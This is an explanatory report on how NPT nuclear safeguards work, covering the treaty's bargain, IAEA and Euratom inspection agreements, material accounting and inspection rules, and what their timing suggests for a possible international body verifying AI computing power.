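# Accepting inspections as a condition of joining: nuclear safeguards under the NPT and what they suggest for an AI body

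## The treaty, the agency and the agreement between them

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, entered into force on 5 March 1970 and has 191 parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, checks that they keep the promise. Its inspectors audit records, measure nuclear material, and maintain seals and cameras at nuclear plants. This accounting, reporting, monitoring and inspection are collectively called safeguards. In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

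The treaty is a bargain between states that had nuclear weapons in the 1960s and states that did not. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints its short text. States without the weapons agree not to make or receive them (Article II), and they accept IAEA safeguards to verify this (Article III). In return they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a right to share in the related trade and know-how (Article IV). The states that already had weapons agree not to pass them on or help anyone else make them (Article I). Every party agrees to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI).

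Only the states without nuclear weapons therefore have a duty to accept inspections, and the nuclear powers' side of the bargain, pursuing disarmament under Article VI, is still a source of complaint. In October 2026 Equatorial Guinea's ambassador to the United Nations urged the nuclear powers to honour that article and said the treaty's indefinite extension did not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, according to Guinea Ecuatorial Press' *Guinea Ecuatorial aboga por el desarme global* (2026).

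Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet this definition, though France and China did not join the treaty until 1992. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to give up its arsenal. Changing the date would require an amendment, which needs the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states as well as a majority of the parties.

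### What inspectors count

IAEA inspectors mainly keep track of uranium and plutonium rather than look for bombs, because every known nuclear weapon needs one or the other and producing them in the right form is the hard part of making a weapon. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a chemical process called reprocessing separates it out. Both technologies also have civilian uses, so an inspector learns much more from measuring what goes into and comes out of an enrichment plant than from seeing the plant itself.

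The IAEA has a unit, the effective kilogram, that accounts for how much a kilogram of different nuclear materials matters. *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) includes a document that defines it. For plutonium, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms. For uranium with an enrichment of 1 per cent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. One kilogram of weapons-grade uranium at 90 per cent is 0.81 effective kilograms (0.9 × 0.9), and one kilogram of reactor-fuel uranium at 5 per cent is 0.0025, so 324 kilograms of the reactor-fuel grade count the same as one kilogram of the weapons grade.

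The agency's staff estimate how long a state would need to complete each possible route to weapons material and sort the routes into near term (two years or less), medium term and long term (five years or more). The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that short routes get more frequent and intensive checks, as do routes that run through separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 per cent or above).

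Iran is the current example of a failure to account for nuclear material. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that it had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium there since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The inspectors' inability to account for this material is alarming even without proof that Iran is assembling a weapon.

### Party, member, signatory of an agreement

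Being party to the NPT, a member of the IAEA and under safeguards are three different conditions, though people often speak of them as one. A state enters each by a separate act.

A state becomes a party to the NPT by depositing an instrument of ratification or accession with the governments in London, Moscow or Washington, and the treaty binds it from that day. The IAEA is a separate organisation with its own founding document (the Statute), budget and votes, and a state joins it separately. A state comes under safeguards by negotiating an agreement with the IAEA, which takes effect once the state has met its domestic legal requirements for bringing it into force. Joining the treaty obliges the state to conclude such an agreement, but does not put one in place or make the state a member of the agency.

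The agency and the treaty are separate because the agency is older. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, trace the agency to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957 to both promote and control nuclear energy. Until then, exporting countries had relied on their customers' promises of peaceful use, and some had sent their own inspectors to check. They began to hand that work to the new agency. Negotiations on the NPT started only in 1965, and during them the IAEA agreed to take on verification. The treaty's drafters therefore used an existing inspectorate, which already had its own members, practices and contracts.

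India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, but all three are members of the IAEA and have safeguards agreements in force, though only for particular facilities and materials. Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, acceded to the NPT on 1 November 1984 but still had no safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2025. It is not a member of the IAEA either. According to Guinea Ecuatorial Press, its ambassador met an agency official in October 2026 to go over the steps for joining.

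Argentina and Brazil, unusually, had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA before they joined the NPT. The agreement, which covers all their nuclear material, entered into force in March 1994, according to the IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025). Argentina joined the treaty eleven months later and Brazil in September 1998. For four and a half years, Brazil accepted inspections as thorough as the treaty requires without being a party to it. When it joined, the existing agreement met its new obligation.

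A state can also have an agreement without being a member of the agency, so the IAEA's standard text for parties to the treaty has alternative clauses on costs. A member and the agency each bear their own costs, while a non-member must reimburse the agency for the full cost of safeguards under the agreement.

The NPT has 191 parties, counting North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 remains legally contested, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) notes. In mid-2025 the IAEA also had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, but they were not all the same states. Three parties to the treaty had no agreement, and three states outside it had one. The totals stopped matching in 2026, when Guinea and Somalia brought agreements into force, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic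 service.

### Three families of agreement

Safeguards agreements differ in how much of a country they cover, and the differences follow a state's standing under the NPT.

Item-specific agreements are the oldest kind. The IAEA wrote its first safeguards procedures in 1959 for a single research reactor in Japan, JRR-3, which ran on Canadian uranium. General rules followed in 1961, and the version still in use, INFCIRC/66, was developed between 1965 and 1968. (INFCIRC is short for "information circular", the agency's document series.) An agreement of this type covers the reactor, fuel or equipment it names and any nuclear material the state produces with them. The state promises not to use any of it to further a military purpose. Inspectors may visit a reactor more often if it has more nuclear material. A reactor with no more than one effective kilogram gets no routine inspections, and one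 with more than sixty is open to inspectors at all times. But they may not inspect anything the agreement does not cover, including a weapons programme. For 2024 the IAEA concluded that the safeguarded items in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful activities, but this conclusion gives no assurance about anything else those three countries do.

The NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards agreements. Such an agreement follows a standard text of 1972, INFCIRC/153, and covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, whether produced domestically or imported. It covers much more than an item-specific agreement but prohibits fewer uses. The state must not divert material to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives, but it may put the material to other military uses. For instance, it could fuel a submarine reactor, and the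 IAEA would suspend safeguards on that fuel for as long as the use lasted. The agreement's stated objective is to detect diversion in time and to deter it "by the risk of early detection", but even these comprehensive safeguards do not physically prevent diversion.

Article III does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. Each has still concluded a voluntary offer agreement, under which the IAEA may apply safeguards to civilian facilities that the state has put forward. In practice the IAEA inspects few of them. A summary of the IAEA's findings for 2024 by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, puts the number of selected facilities at ten across all five countries. The agreements also allow the states to withdraw material from safeguards. They have some value as a gesture of equal treatment, but inspections under them cannot verify much about a country that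 is free to keep an arsenal.

### What the Board of Governors does

The IAEA's staff, under a Director General, carry out inspections and write the reports. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, makes the politically important decisions. The Korea Times (2026) and other newspapers now follow its quarterly meetings mainly for news of Iran, but much of the Board's work is routine. It approves the officials who serve as inspectors and the text of safeguards agreements, as it did for Equatorial Guinea and Somalia in the year to June 2025. Once a year it considers the agency's report on how safeguards have worked in practice. Governments also use this discussion to press states that have not yet brought their agreements into force. At the June 2026 meeting, the European Union called on all remaining states to do so "without further delay".

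Disputes with a state also go to the Board, which has two main powers under the standard comprehensive text. If the Director General reports that an action by the state is essential and urgent for verification, the Board can call on the state to take it at once, even while the two sides are arguing about what the agreement means. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, it can report the matter to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance.

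Under that second power, the Board need only find that the agency cannot verify that nothing has been diverted. It does not have to prove diversion, so a state gains no legal protection by withholding information from inspectors. Most other disputes under the agreement can go to a three-member arbitral tribunal, but such a finding cannot.

The Board has no force of its own. It can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials the agency supplied. Beyond that, as Carlson and colleagues describe, coercion is up to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise military action, though any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto either.

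Iran shows the limits of a safeguards agreement. It has been an NPT party since 1970, and its comprehensive agreement is in force. The IAEA Board found it in non-compliance in 2025 and had a further resolution on the agreement before it on 10 June 2026 (IAEA, 2026). In November, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had still not let inspectors into one of its enrichment plants or shown them the design plans. An agreement in force gives the agency a right of entry and gives the Board grounds to act on a breach, but it cannot make a state let inspectors in.

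Still, Iran has a safeguards agreement that it can breach. A state that has joined the treaty and has no such agreement with the IAEA is failing in its duty to negotiate one, but inspectors have no right to enter it. The people who drafted the NPT chose to let states join before concluding an agreement. Governments that wanted an international body to check one another's AI computing power would also have to decide when, and in what form, a state that joins must let inspectors in.

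## Before joining, after joining, or before buying: three ways to require inspections

A group of states can require inspections before a state joins, after it joins, or when it wants to buy something the others sell. In each case the state signs an agreement and lets inspectors in, but the three approaches differ in who can insist on this and for how long.

An entry condition is a requirement that a state must meet before it becomes a member. Existing members enforce it by refusing to admit a state that does not comply, which leaves that state outside the organization, without its benefits or duties. The members' leverage over an applicant is strongest just before they decide, and they lose most of it once the applicant joins.

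When the duty to accept inspections applies after joining, a state takes it on as a member and may have a set time to fulfil it. Enforcement depends on the body the members have created and the powers they gave it. Pressure to comply tends to peak around any deadline, and then depends on how much the other members still care. A state that does not comply is in breach but remains a member.

A condition of supply is a requirement a state must meet before exporters will sell it controlled goods. Exporting governments enforce it when they decide whether to license a sale. A state that does not comply goes without the goods, regardless of what it has or hasn't joined. The pressure to comply is strongest when the state needs the goods, and it returns with every new order, but it doesn't affect a state that buys nothing.

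### Joining the EU

In nuclear inspections, the European Union comes closest to making inspections a condition of entry. Its members also belong to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which has its own inspectors. Ten states joined on 1 May 2004. The Euratom Treaty bound them "from the date of accession" under the *Act concerning the conditions of accession of the Czech Republic* and the nine others, so they had no separate inspection agreement with Euratom to negotiate afterwards. According to the European Commission's *Summary of the activities carried out during 2004 and 2005* (2006), Commission inspectors began working in the new members' nuclear installations that day.

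The ten new members had to accept Euratom's inspection law as part of joining, and it then applied without any further step on their part. Euratom did not have to inspect them first. Reporting took longer to set up. The Commission began installing reporting software for the new members' plant operators in the second half of 2004 and expected routine use only from early 2006. The current rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), are tighter and give operators in a newly joined state 30 days to list all the nuclear material they hold.

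The European Commission can still enforce inspections after a country has joined, because it can turn to a court. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the President of the EU's Court of Justice to rule within three days on whether to compel an inspection that anyone opposes. In 2004–05 the Commission decided to take one member state to court for failing to guarantee that it would account for all its nuclear material and give inspectors access to it. The EU's success with automatic inspections owes a good deal to these enforcement powers, and few international bodies have anything comparable.

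The ten were not new to inspections either. The IAEA Bulletin's *Nuclear Energy Among Choices Facing the Bigger EU* (2004) noted that the five with nuclear power plants already had safeguards agreements with the IAEA. All ten were due to move to the joint agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and its members, though not immediately on entry. By December 2005 only Slovakia and Estonia had completed the procedures. The other eight stayed under their own IAEA agreements until they had done the same, so there was no gap in coverage.

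### Joining the IAEA

The IAEA does not require its members to accept comprehensive safeguards. Under its Statute, a new member needs a recommendation from the Board of Governors and approval from the General Conference, in which every member has a vote. The two bodies must determine that the state is able and willing to carry out the obligations of membership, and they consider whether it will act in line with the UN Charter. The Statute does not list a safeguards agreement among these criteria. Founding members did not need this approval. A UN member became one by signing the Statute within ninety days of its opening for signature in October 1956 and then ratifying it.

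The Statute instead ties inspections to the agency's help and to states' requests. A member that asks the agency for help with a nuclear project, such as fuel for a research reactor, must promise not to use that help for any military purpose and must accept safeguards on the project. Otherwise the agency inspects when a state, or the parties to a deal between states, ask it to. Comprehensive safeguards begin with such a request, which the NPT requires its non-nuclear-weapon parties to make. Because membership alone does not require inspections, India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, can belong to the agency with only some of their facilities under safeguards.

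The General Conference can suspend a member that persistently violates the Statute or an agreement made under it. This takes a two-thirds majority and a recommendation from the Board. But a member that has never concluded a safeguards agreement can't be suspended for violating one.

### Joining the NPT

The NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections after they join. Under Article III.1 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), each of these states undertakes to accept safeguards under an agreement "to be negotiated and concluded" with the IAEA. Article III.4 sets a deadline for bringing the agreement into force. No clause sets a penalty for missing it or names a body that could impose one.

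The NPT also has no body that decides on admission. Any state may accede at any time, and the three depositary governments receive its documents without a vote. Making safeguards a condition of entry would have required either such a body or a rule that a state could deposit its documents only with a safeguards agreement attached.

The drafters settled for less because they could barely agree on inspections at all. Carlson and colleagues recount that the United States and the Soviet Union left Article III blank when they presented identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967. The dispute was over Euratom. Bunn (2006), one of the American negotiators, recalls in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* that the Soviets insisted on IAEA inspections in West Germany and Italy, while those two countries did not want inspectors who might be Soviet nationals.

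The Americans wanted time between joining and inspection because the IAEA would first have to reach an agreement with Euratom, according to a declassified government history of the talks (U.S. Department of State, 2018). Euratom legally owned the civil nuclear material in its member countries, and four of its facilities were closed even to host-country officials unless Euratom consented. The Americans asked for a three-year transition, Italy wanted five years, and Soviet negotiators were authorized to offer only eighteen months. In September 1967, Bunn and his Soviet counterparts agreed that Article III could establish only general principles, with the exact terms left to later negotiations with the IAEA. Because inspections would be required only after entry, both sides could commit to them before knowing what they would involve.

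The negotiators also discussed what should happen if a state missed the deadline for a safeguards agreement. Some allies feared a "guillotine" clause, under which IAEA safeguards would apply automatically if the transition period ended without an agreement. William Foster, who led the American delegation, told Washington that the Soviet compromise draft of September 1967 contained no such clause, but Italy's ambassador thought it did. The final treaty sets a deadline but has no provision for applying safeguards automatically, so a state that misses the deadline is in breach but still has no inspectors. A guillotine would have been harder for states to accept in 1968, but it would have closed this gap without barring any state from joining.

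### Buying nuclear goods

Inspections were a condition of supply before the NPT existed. Bunn writes that countries receiving American research reactors under the "Atoms for Peace" plan had to let American inspectors visit them periodically.

Article III.2 of the NPT requires exporters to make this kind of bargain. A party may provide a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material for peaceful purposes, or with equipment specially designed to process, use or produce plutonium or enriched uranium, only if the nuclear material involved will be under safeguards. If a country sells a reactor, for example, inspectors must be able to follow the fuel that goes into it and the plutonium that forms there.

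The duty applies to the seller, including the five nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty does not require to accept inspections at home. It covers sales to any non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not the buyer has joined the treaty. India is a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition, so the rule still applies to India's suppliers even though India has not joined.

The rule's reach into the buyer's country is more limited. On its plainest reading, Article III.2 applies to the material in the transaction, so a buyer could accept inspections at an imported reactor and keep a home-built one closed. But the article also refers to "the safeguards required by this Article", which could be read to mean that the buyer must accept comprehensive safeguards, and exporters in the Nuclear Suppliers Group later adopted stricter rules of their own. Each government applies Article III.2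 to its own exporters, and no treaty body reviews the sale. A country that mines its own uranium and builds its own plants may never need a foreign supplier.

The NPT's export rule has some of the same effect as making inspections a condition of joining. A state can join the treaty and put off its safeguards agreement, but other parties may not sell it nuclear fuel or a reactor until safeguards cover the material. A state that depends on imports therefore has to let inspectors in before it has much for them to inspect.

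### Should inspections come first?

The argument for requiring inspections before admission is that a state will concede most while it is still asking to join, and the other members lose that leverage once it has joined. A member without inspections also enjoys a status it has not earned. On this view, members should admit a state only after it has concluded an inspection agreement.

EU enlargement is good evidence for the point about leverage. According to the IAEA Bulletin, Lithuania had to agree to close both of its nuclear power units, which produced about 80 per cent of its electricity, and Slovakia had to agree to close two of its six. Bulgaria's terms of accession included closing four units at its Kozloduy plant. Governments would be very unlikely to accept this from an organisation they already belonged to, but these countries were getting EU membership in return, as well as money.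 The European Commission reports €138 million for decommissioning in Lithuania and Slovakia in 2004 and €139 million for 2005. The NPT has much less to offer applicants.

An applicant can also have leverage before it joins. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the NPT between August 1968 and November 1969, then delayed ratification while the IAEA negotiated its new safeguards standards. Bunn says the delay gave them enough bargaining power to protect Euratom's position. Foster had noted in 1967 that the Euratom states could withhold ratification "if negotiations became sticky". All five ratified on 2 May 1975, more than five years after the treaty entered into force. The superpowers wanted West Germany in the treaty, so threatening to leave it out would have achieved little.

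Keeping a state out also has a drawback, because the state then takes on none of the treaty's other obligations either. An NPT party with no safeguards agreement has still renounced nuclear weapons and promised not to export nuclear material without safeguards. It must also give three months' notice and its reasons if it wants to leave. These promises are weaker without inspections, but they let other governments point to a breach if the state starts a weapons programme. For a treaty meant to include nearly every country, this is a strong reason to let states join before inspections are in place.

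The complaint about unearned status is also partly justified. A party without a safeguards agreement can attend review conferences, vote on amendments and claim the treaty's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Equatorial Guinea, for example, pressed the nuclear powers on disarmament after four decades in the treaty without a safeguards agreement in force.

The usual reply is that a state with no reactor and hardly any nuclear material gains little from delaying inspections, because it has nothing to divert and Article III.2 restricts its imports. This is reasonable for many small countries, but it assumes that the state really has nothing, which is something safeguards are meant to check. The reply also fails once the state begins a programme with its own uranium, which is when other governments would most want inspectors there and when the state has most to gain from delaying them.

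### Nothing to sign in 1970

The NPT's first parties could not have concluded the model safeguards agreement when they joined, because it did not exist yet. The IAEA's Board set up a committee to work out the content of the new agreements only in April 1970, a month after the treaty entered into force. Nearly 50 states took part, and Carlson and colleagues record that the committee met 82 times and finished on 10 March 1971. By then dozens of states had been parties for a year. Ireland had ratified on 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature. If the drafters had required states to conclude the model agreement on joining, the treaty could not have entered into force before 1971.

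States could have used the older safeguards rules as a stopgap. Mexico did so under a separate treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Mexico's agreement of September 1968 placed all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, using procedures written for individual facilities, and a comprehensive agreement under the NPT replaced it in 1973. But Mexico had volunteered, whereas West Germany and Italy were resisting IAEA inspectors altogether. Demanding that they accept the old rules at once would probably have kept them out of the NPT for longer.

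The obstacle disappeared once the IAEA had its model text. States that joined later could have concluded their safeguards agreements before joining, as Argentina and Brazil eventually did. The treaty still did not require this, and adding the requirement would take an amendment. Under Article VIII, any of the five nuclear-weapon states, or any other party then on the IAEA's Board, could block one.

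## What a comprehensive safeguards agreement requires

The committee that finished its work in March 1971 wrote a template, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Its 116 paragraphs set out what each state's agreement should contain.

In paragraph 1, the state promises to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material (uranium, plutonium and thorium), including any it controls abroad. Paragraph 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of this material.

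Safeguards do not cover mines or ore-processing plants, and the full procedures start only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. Before then, the state only reports its imports and its exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. It can also ask the agency to exempt small amounts of material, such as a kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium.

### What the state hands over, and when

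A state has to set up its own system of accounting for nuclear material before the IAEA can check it. The state divides its nuclear programme into "material balance areas", each a plant or part of a plant where the operator can measure all the material that enters and leaves and take stock of what is inside. Operators must keep records for each area for at least five years. The agency has to make full use of this national system and avoid duplicating it, so the state does most of the measuring, and inspectors then make independent measurements to check the results.

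The state must send an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. If an agreement takes effect on 10 March, the report describes the stocks on 31 March and must be sent by 30 April. The IAEA builds its inventory for the whole country from this report, so if the state leaves out a stockpile, the initial accounts will still balance.

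The state also describes each plant's purpose, capacity and location, how nuclear material moves through it, and how the operator keeps track of that material. Inspectors may visit to check this design information. They use it to define the material balance areas and to choose "strategic points", the places where measurements, seals and cameras should together provide all the information they need. A state worried about secrets can keep its most sensitive drawings in the country and let IAEA staff read them there.

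These choices go into the subsidiary arrangements, a more technical document with a general part and an attachment for each facility. The state and the IAEA must make every effort to bring it into force within 90 days of the agreement, and can take longer only if both agree. The IAEA can apply safeguards to the material in the initial report before then.

The subsidiary arrangements also set when a state must tell inspectors about a new plant. INFCIRC/153 requires only that the state provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives. The original rule, known as Code 3.1, normally set the deadline at 180 days before the first delivery, so a state could build most of an enrichment plant in secret and still comply. The modified Code 3.1 requires the information as soon as the state decides to build the plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first.

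The state and the agency can change the subsidiary arrangements without amending the agreement, which makes a rule like this easier to tighten. But Iran stopped applying the modified rule in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that does not apply it. The agency says the rule still binds Iran, but it has received no early designs for the reactors Iran has announced.

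Once the system is running, the state must report every change in its stocks within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. It must also send a full balance for the area within 30 days of each physical stock check. If it may have lost more than an agreed amount of material, or if a barrier has unexpectedly changed so that someone could remove material without permission, it must send a special report "without delay". In November 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that it owed a special report on its bombed plants. By June 2026 Iran had not confirmed the status of any of them.

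### Does the material add up?

Material balance accounting is much like a stock check in a warehouse. For each area and period, the operator works out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that makes plutonium fuel might open the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receive 300 kg and ship 310 kg, which should leave 110 kg. If the staff then measure 109.2 kg, the 0.8 kg difference is the material unaccounted for.

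A gap like this can arise without any theft of plutonium, because scales and laboratory analyses have errors and some material sticks in pipes and filters. The result can even be negative, if staff find more than they expected. The IAEA must therefore give the limits of accuracy along with the amount, to show whether measurement error could explain the gap. If the plant's balance is accurate to within 1 kg, measurement error could explain a gap of 0.8 kg, but a gap of 6 kg would need another explanation.

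A state that wanted to divert material from its own plant would try to falsify one of the four entries. Inspectors therefore compare the state's reports with the operator's records, make their own measurements and take duplicate samples for analysis. Seals and cameras help them confirm that nobody has touched material they have already measured. A state might also "borrow" material from another plant to fill a gap on the day of the stock check. Carlson and colleagues note that the agency developed countrywide checks to deal with this.

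Material accounting works less well in very large plants. Measurement error tends to grow with the amount of material, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. If the error is 1 per cent of a year's throughput, a plant handling 100 kg of plutonium a year could lose 1 kg without anyone noticing, and one handling 8,000 kg could lose 80 kg. Carlson and colleagues report that the IAEA and a group of states had to develop special guidelines for the largest reprocessing plants, where accounting could not detect the loss of one bomb's worth in a year.

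### A bomb's worth, detected in time

INFCIRC/153 makes the objective of safeguards the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but its list of definitions includes neither term. A standing group of advisers to the IAEA provided the working figures. A significant quantity is the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear weapon, allowing for losses in processing. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

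Iran's missing stockpile is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kg each. Newspapers round this to ten weapons, as in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, though Iran would first have to enrich the uranium further.

Whether detection is "timely" depends on how long a state would need to turn the diverted material into something usable in a weapon. In estimating that time, the IAEA assumes the state may already have a secret plant ready to process the material.

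| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not in spent fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20 per cent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

These goals help the agency plan its inspections, but it can meet them and still miss a weapons programme. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, points to four prominent cases of illicit nuclear activity in which the IAEA formally appeared to meet its goals while the violations continued. The agency detected only one of the four, in North Korea.

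The IAEA is far from meeting these goals in Iran. The one-month limit applies to the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the IAEA had been unable to verify for a year and a half by November 2026. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026).

### Where inspectors may go, and for how many days

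Inspectors begin with ad hoc inspections to check the initial report. They may go anywhere that the report or these inspections indicate there is nuclear material. They can also use ad hoc inspections to check material before the state exports it or after it arrives from abroad.

Once the subsidiary arrangements specify the strategic points, routine inspections replace the earlier, broader ones. In a routine inspection, inspectors may see only those points and the operator's records. Even a reluctant government therefore has some reason to finish the technical paperwork, because doing so narrows inspectors' access.

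The IAEA template requires the agency to give a week's notice before visits to check the initial report. Routine inspections need only 24 hours' notice at stores and processing plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, and a week elsewhere, including at power reactors. The agency may make some routine visits unannounced, though where practicable it should tell the state roughly when to expect them.

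The state has some control over the visits too. It can turn down a proposed inspector, although the Board may consider the matter if repeated refusals impede inspections. It can send officials to accompany inspectors, provided the officials do not delay them. Inspectors may not operate any equipment in the plant or give orders to its staff.

INFCIRC/153 also limits the time that routine inspections can take. Its unit is the man-day, a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours, and 300 man-days make a man-year. A facility with no more than five effective kilograms of nuclear material gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger ones, paragraph 80 sets the annual maximum by type, where E is the facility's stock or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater:

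- For a reactor or a sealed store, the allowance is one-sixth of a man-year, or 50 man-days.
- For any other facility with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, it is 30 × √E man-days, or 450 man-days if that is more.
- For all remaining facilities, it is one-third of a man-year plus 0.4 × E man-days, or 100 + 0.4 × E.

If a country has four power reactors and a factory that makes 500 tonnes of fuel a year from uranium enriched to 4 per cent, inspectors may spend up to 4 × 50 = 200 man-days a year at the reactors. For the factory, E is 500,000 kg × 0.04², or 800 effective kilograms, so the limit is 100 + 0.4 × 800 = 420 man-days. The maximum for the country's entire nuclear industry is therefore 620 man-days, equivalent to about two full-time inspectors. Within that limit, the agency must keep routine inspections to the minimum it needs.

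Before it signs, a government can calculate roughly how much routine inspection its operators will face. The agency can raise the limits on this inspection only if the state agrees and the Board decides that the increase is reasonable.

Because the second formula uses a square root, it allows less inspection per kilogram at larger plutonium plants. A plant handling 900 kg a year can receive up to 900 man-days of inspection, or one per kilogram. At 8,100 kg the maximum is 2,700 man-days, or a third of a man-day per kilogram. Inspectors probably do not need nine times as long to check nine times as much plutonium, but the loss of a bomb's worth is also hardest to detect through accounting at the largest plants.

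### Correct is not the same as complete

Most of these procedures test whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that the declared material is where it should be and in the amounts reported. They are much weaker at testing whether the declaration is complete, so that it covers everything the state has.

A state could mine its own uranium and send some of the ore to a secret processing and enrichment plant. The mine would be outside safeguards. The secret plant would have no material balance area or strategic points, and nobody would report what went in or out. The accounts at every declared plant could still be accurate, so inspectors there would find nothing wrong.

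Routine inspections can still expose a secret programme if it depends on a declared plant. If a hidden plant uses declared fuel, that fuel will be missing from the accounts. If operators put undeclared uranium in a declared reactor to make plutonium, inspectors may notice it. The IAEA designed its early procedures around links like these.

The agency knew that a state could also run a separate, secret programme. Carlson and colleagues explain that it thought its inspectors had no practical way to detect one, and that no government would let them roam its territory looking for secret plants. It expected other countries to pass on anything their intelligence services found. The agency lost that confidence in 1991, when a secret weapons programme was discovered in Iraq, which had a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

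The IAEA's position is that the comprehensive agreement itself authorizes it to check whether a state's declaration is complete, though the agreement gives it limited tools for doing so. Paragraph 2 supports this by obliging the IAEA to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, which it could hardly do if it had to accept the state's own list. But on routine inspections, paragraph 76 allows access only to the strategic points, so inspectors cannot search for material missing from that list.

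### Special inspections

Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's main way to go beyond the strategic points is a special inspection. It can seek one to check a special report, or if it considers the information from the state and from routine inspections inadequate. A special inspection can give inspectors more time at a declared plant or take them to a location the state has never declared.

However, the state has to agree to the extra access, so inspectors can never turn up at a suspected site and demand entry. The state and the IAEA must consult at once, and if they disagree, the question can go to arbitration or to the Board, which may call for urgent action.

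The agency has rarely used this power. Olli Heinonen's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2010, counted only two attempts. In Romania in 1992, inspectors looked into unreported plutonium experiments from the Ceaușescu era, and the agency had its results within about four months. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, from January 1992, counted half a dozen in the previous 20 years. The two may have used different definitions, since extra time at a declared plant also counts as a special inspection.

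Special inspections have been few partly because the agency needs to know where to look. Carlson and colleagues say that it could in principle have used them in Iraq before 1991, but it had no information pointing to particular sites. Another reason is that requesting one amounts to a public statement of distrust. Bailey's *Challenge Inspections* describes the IAEA developing new approaches to avoid relying on "adversarial" special inspections.

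After the discoveries in Iraq, the Board concluded that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only". Some people took this to mean the agency need never use them, but Heinonen disagrees. He argues that they are rare because most states cooperate, and that the agency should ask for one whenever it reaches an impasse. South Korea and Libya, for example, gave inspectors all the access they requested, so the agency didn't need a special inspection in either country.

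Syria had not cooperated in this way. Israel had reportedly bombed a building there in 2007, and inspectors later found uranium particles at the site. Satellite images and purchase records suggested that Syria had been building a reactor. Syria was reluctant to give the IAEA access to the relevant people, places and documents, and Heinonen argued that the agency should demand a special inspection immediately.

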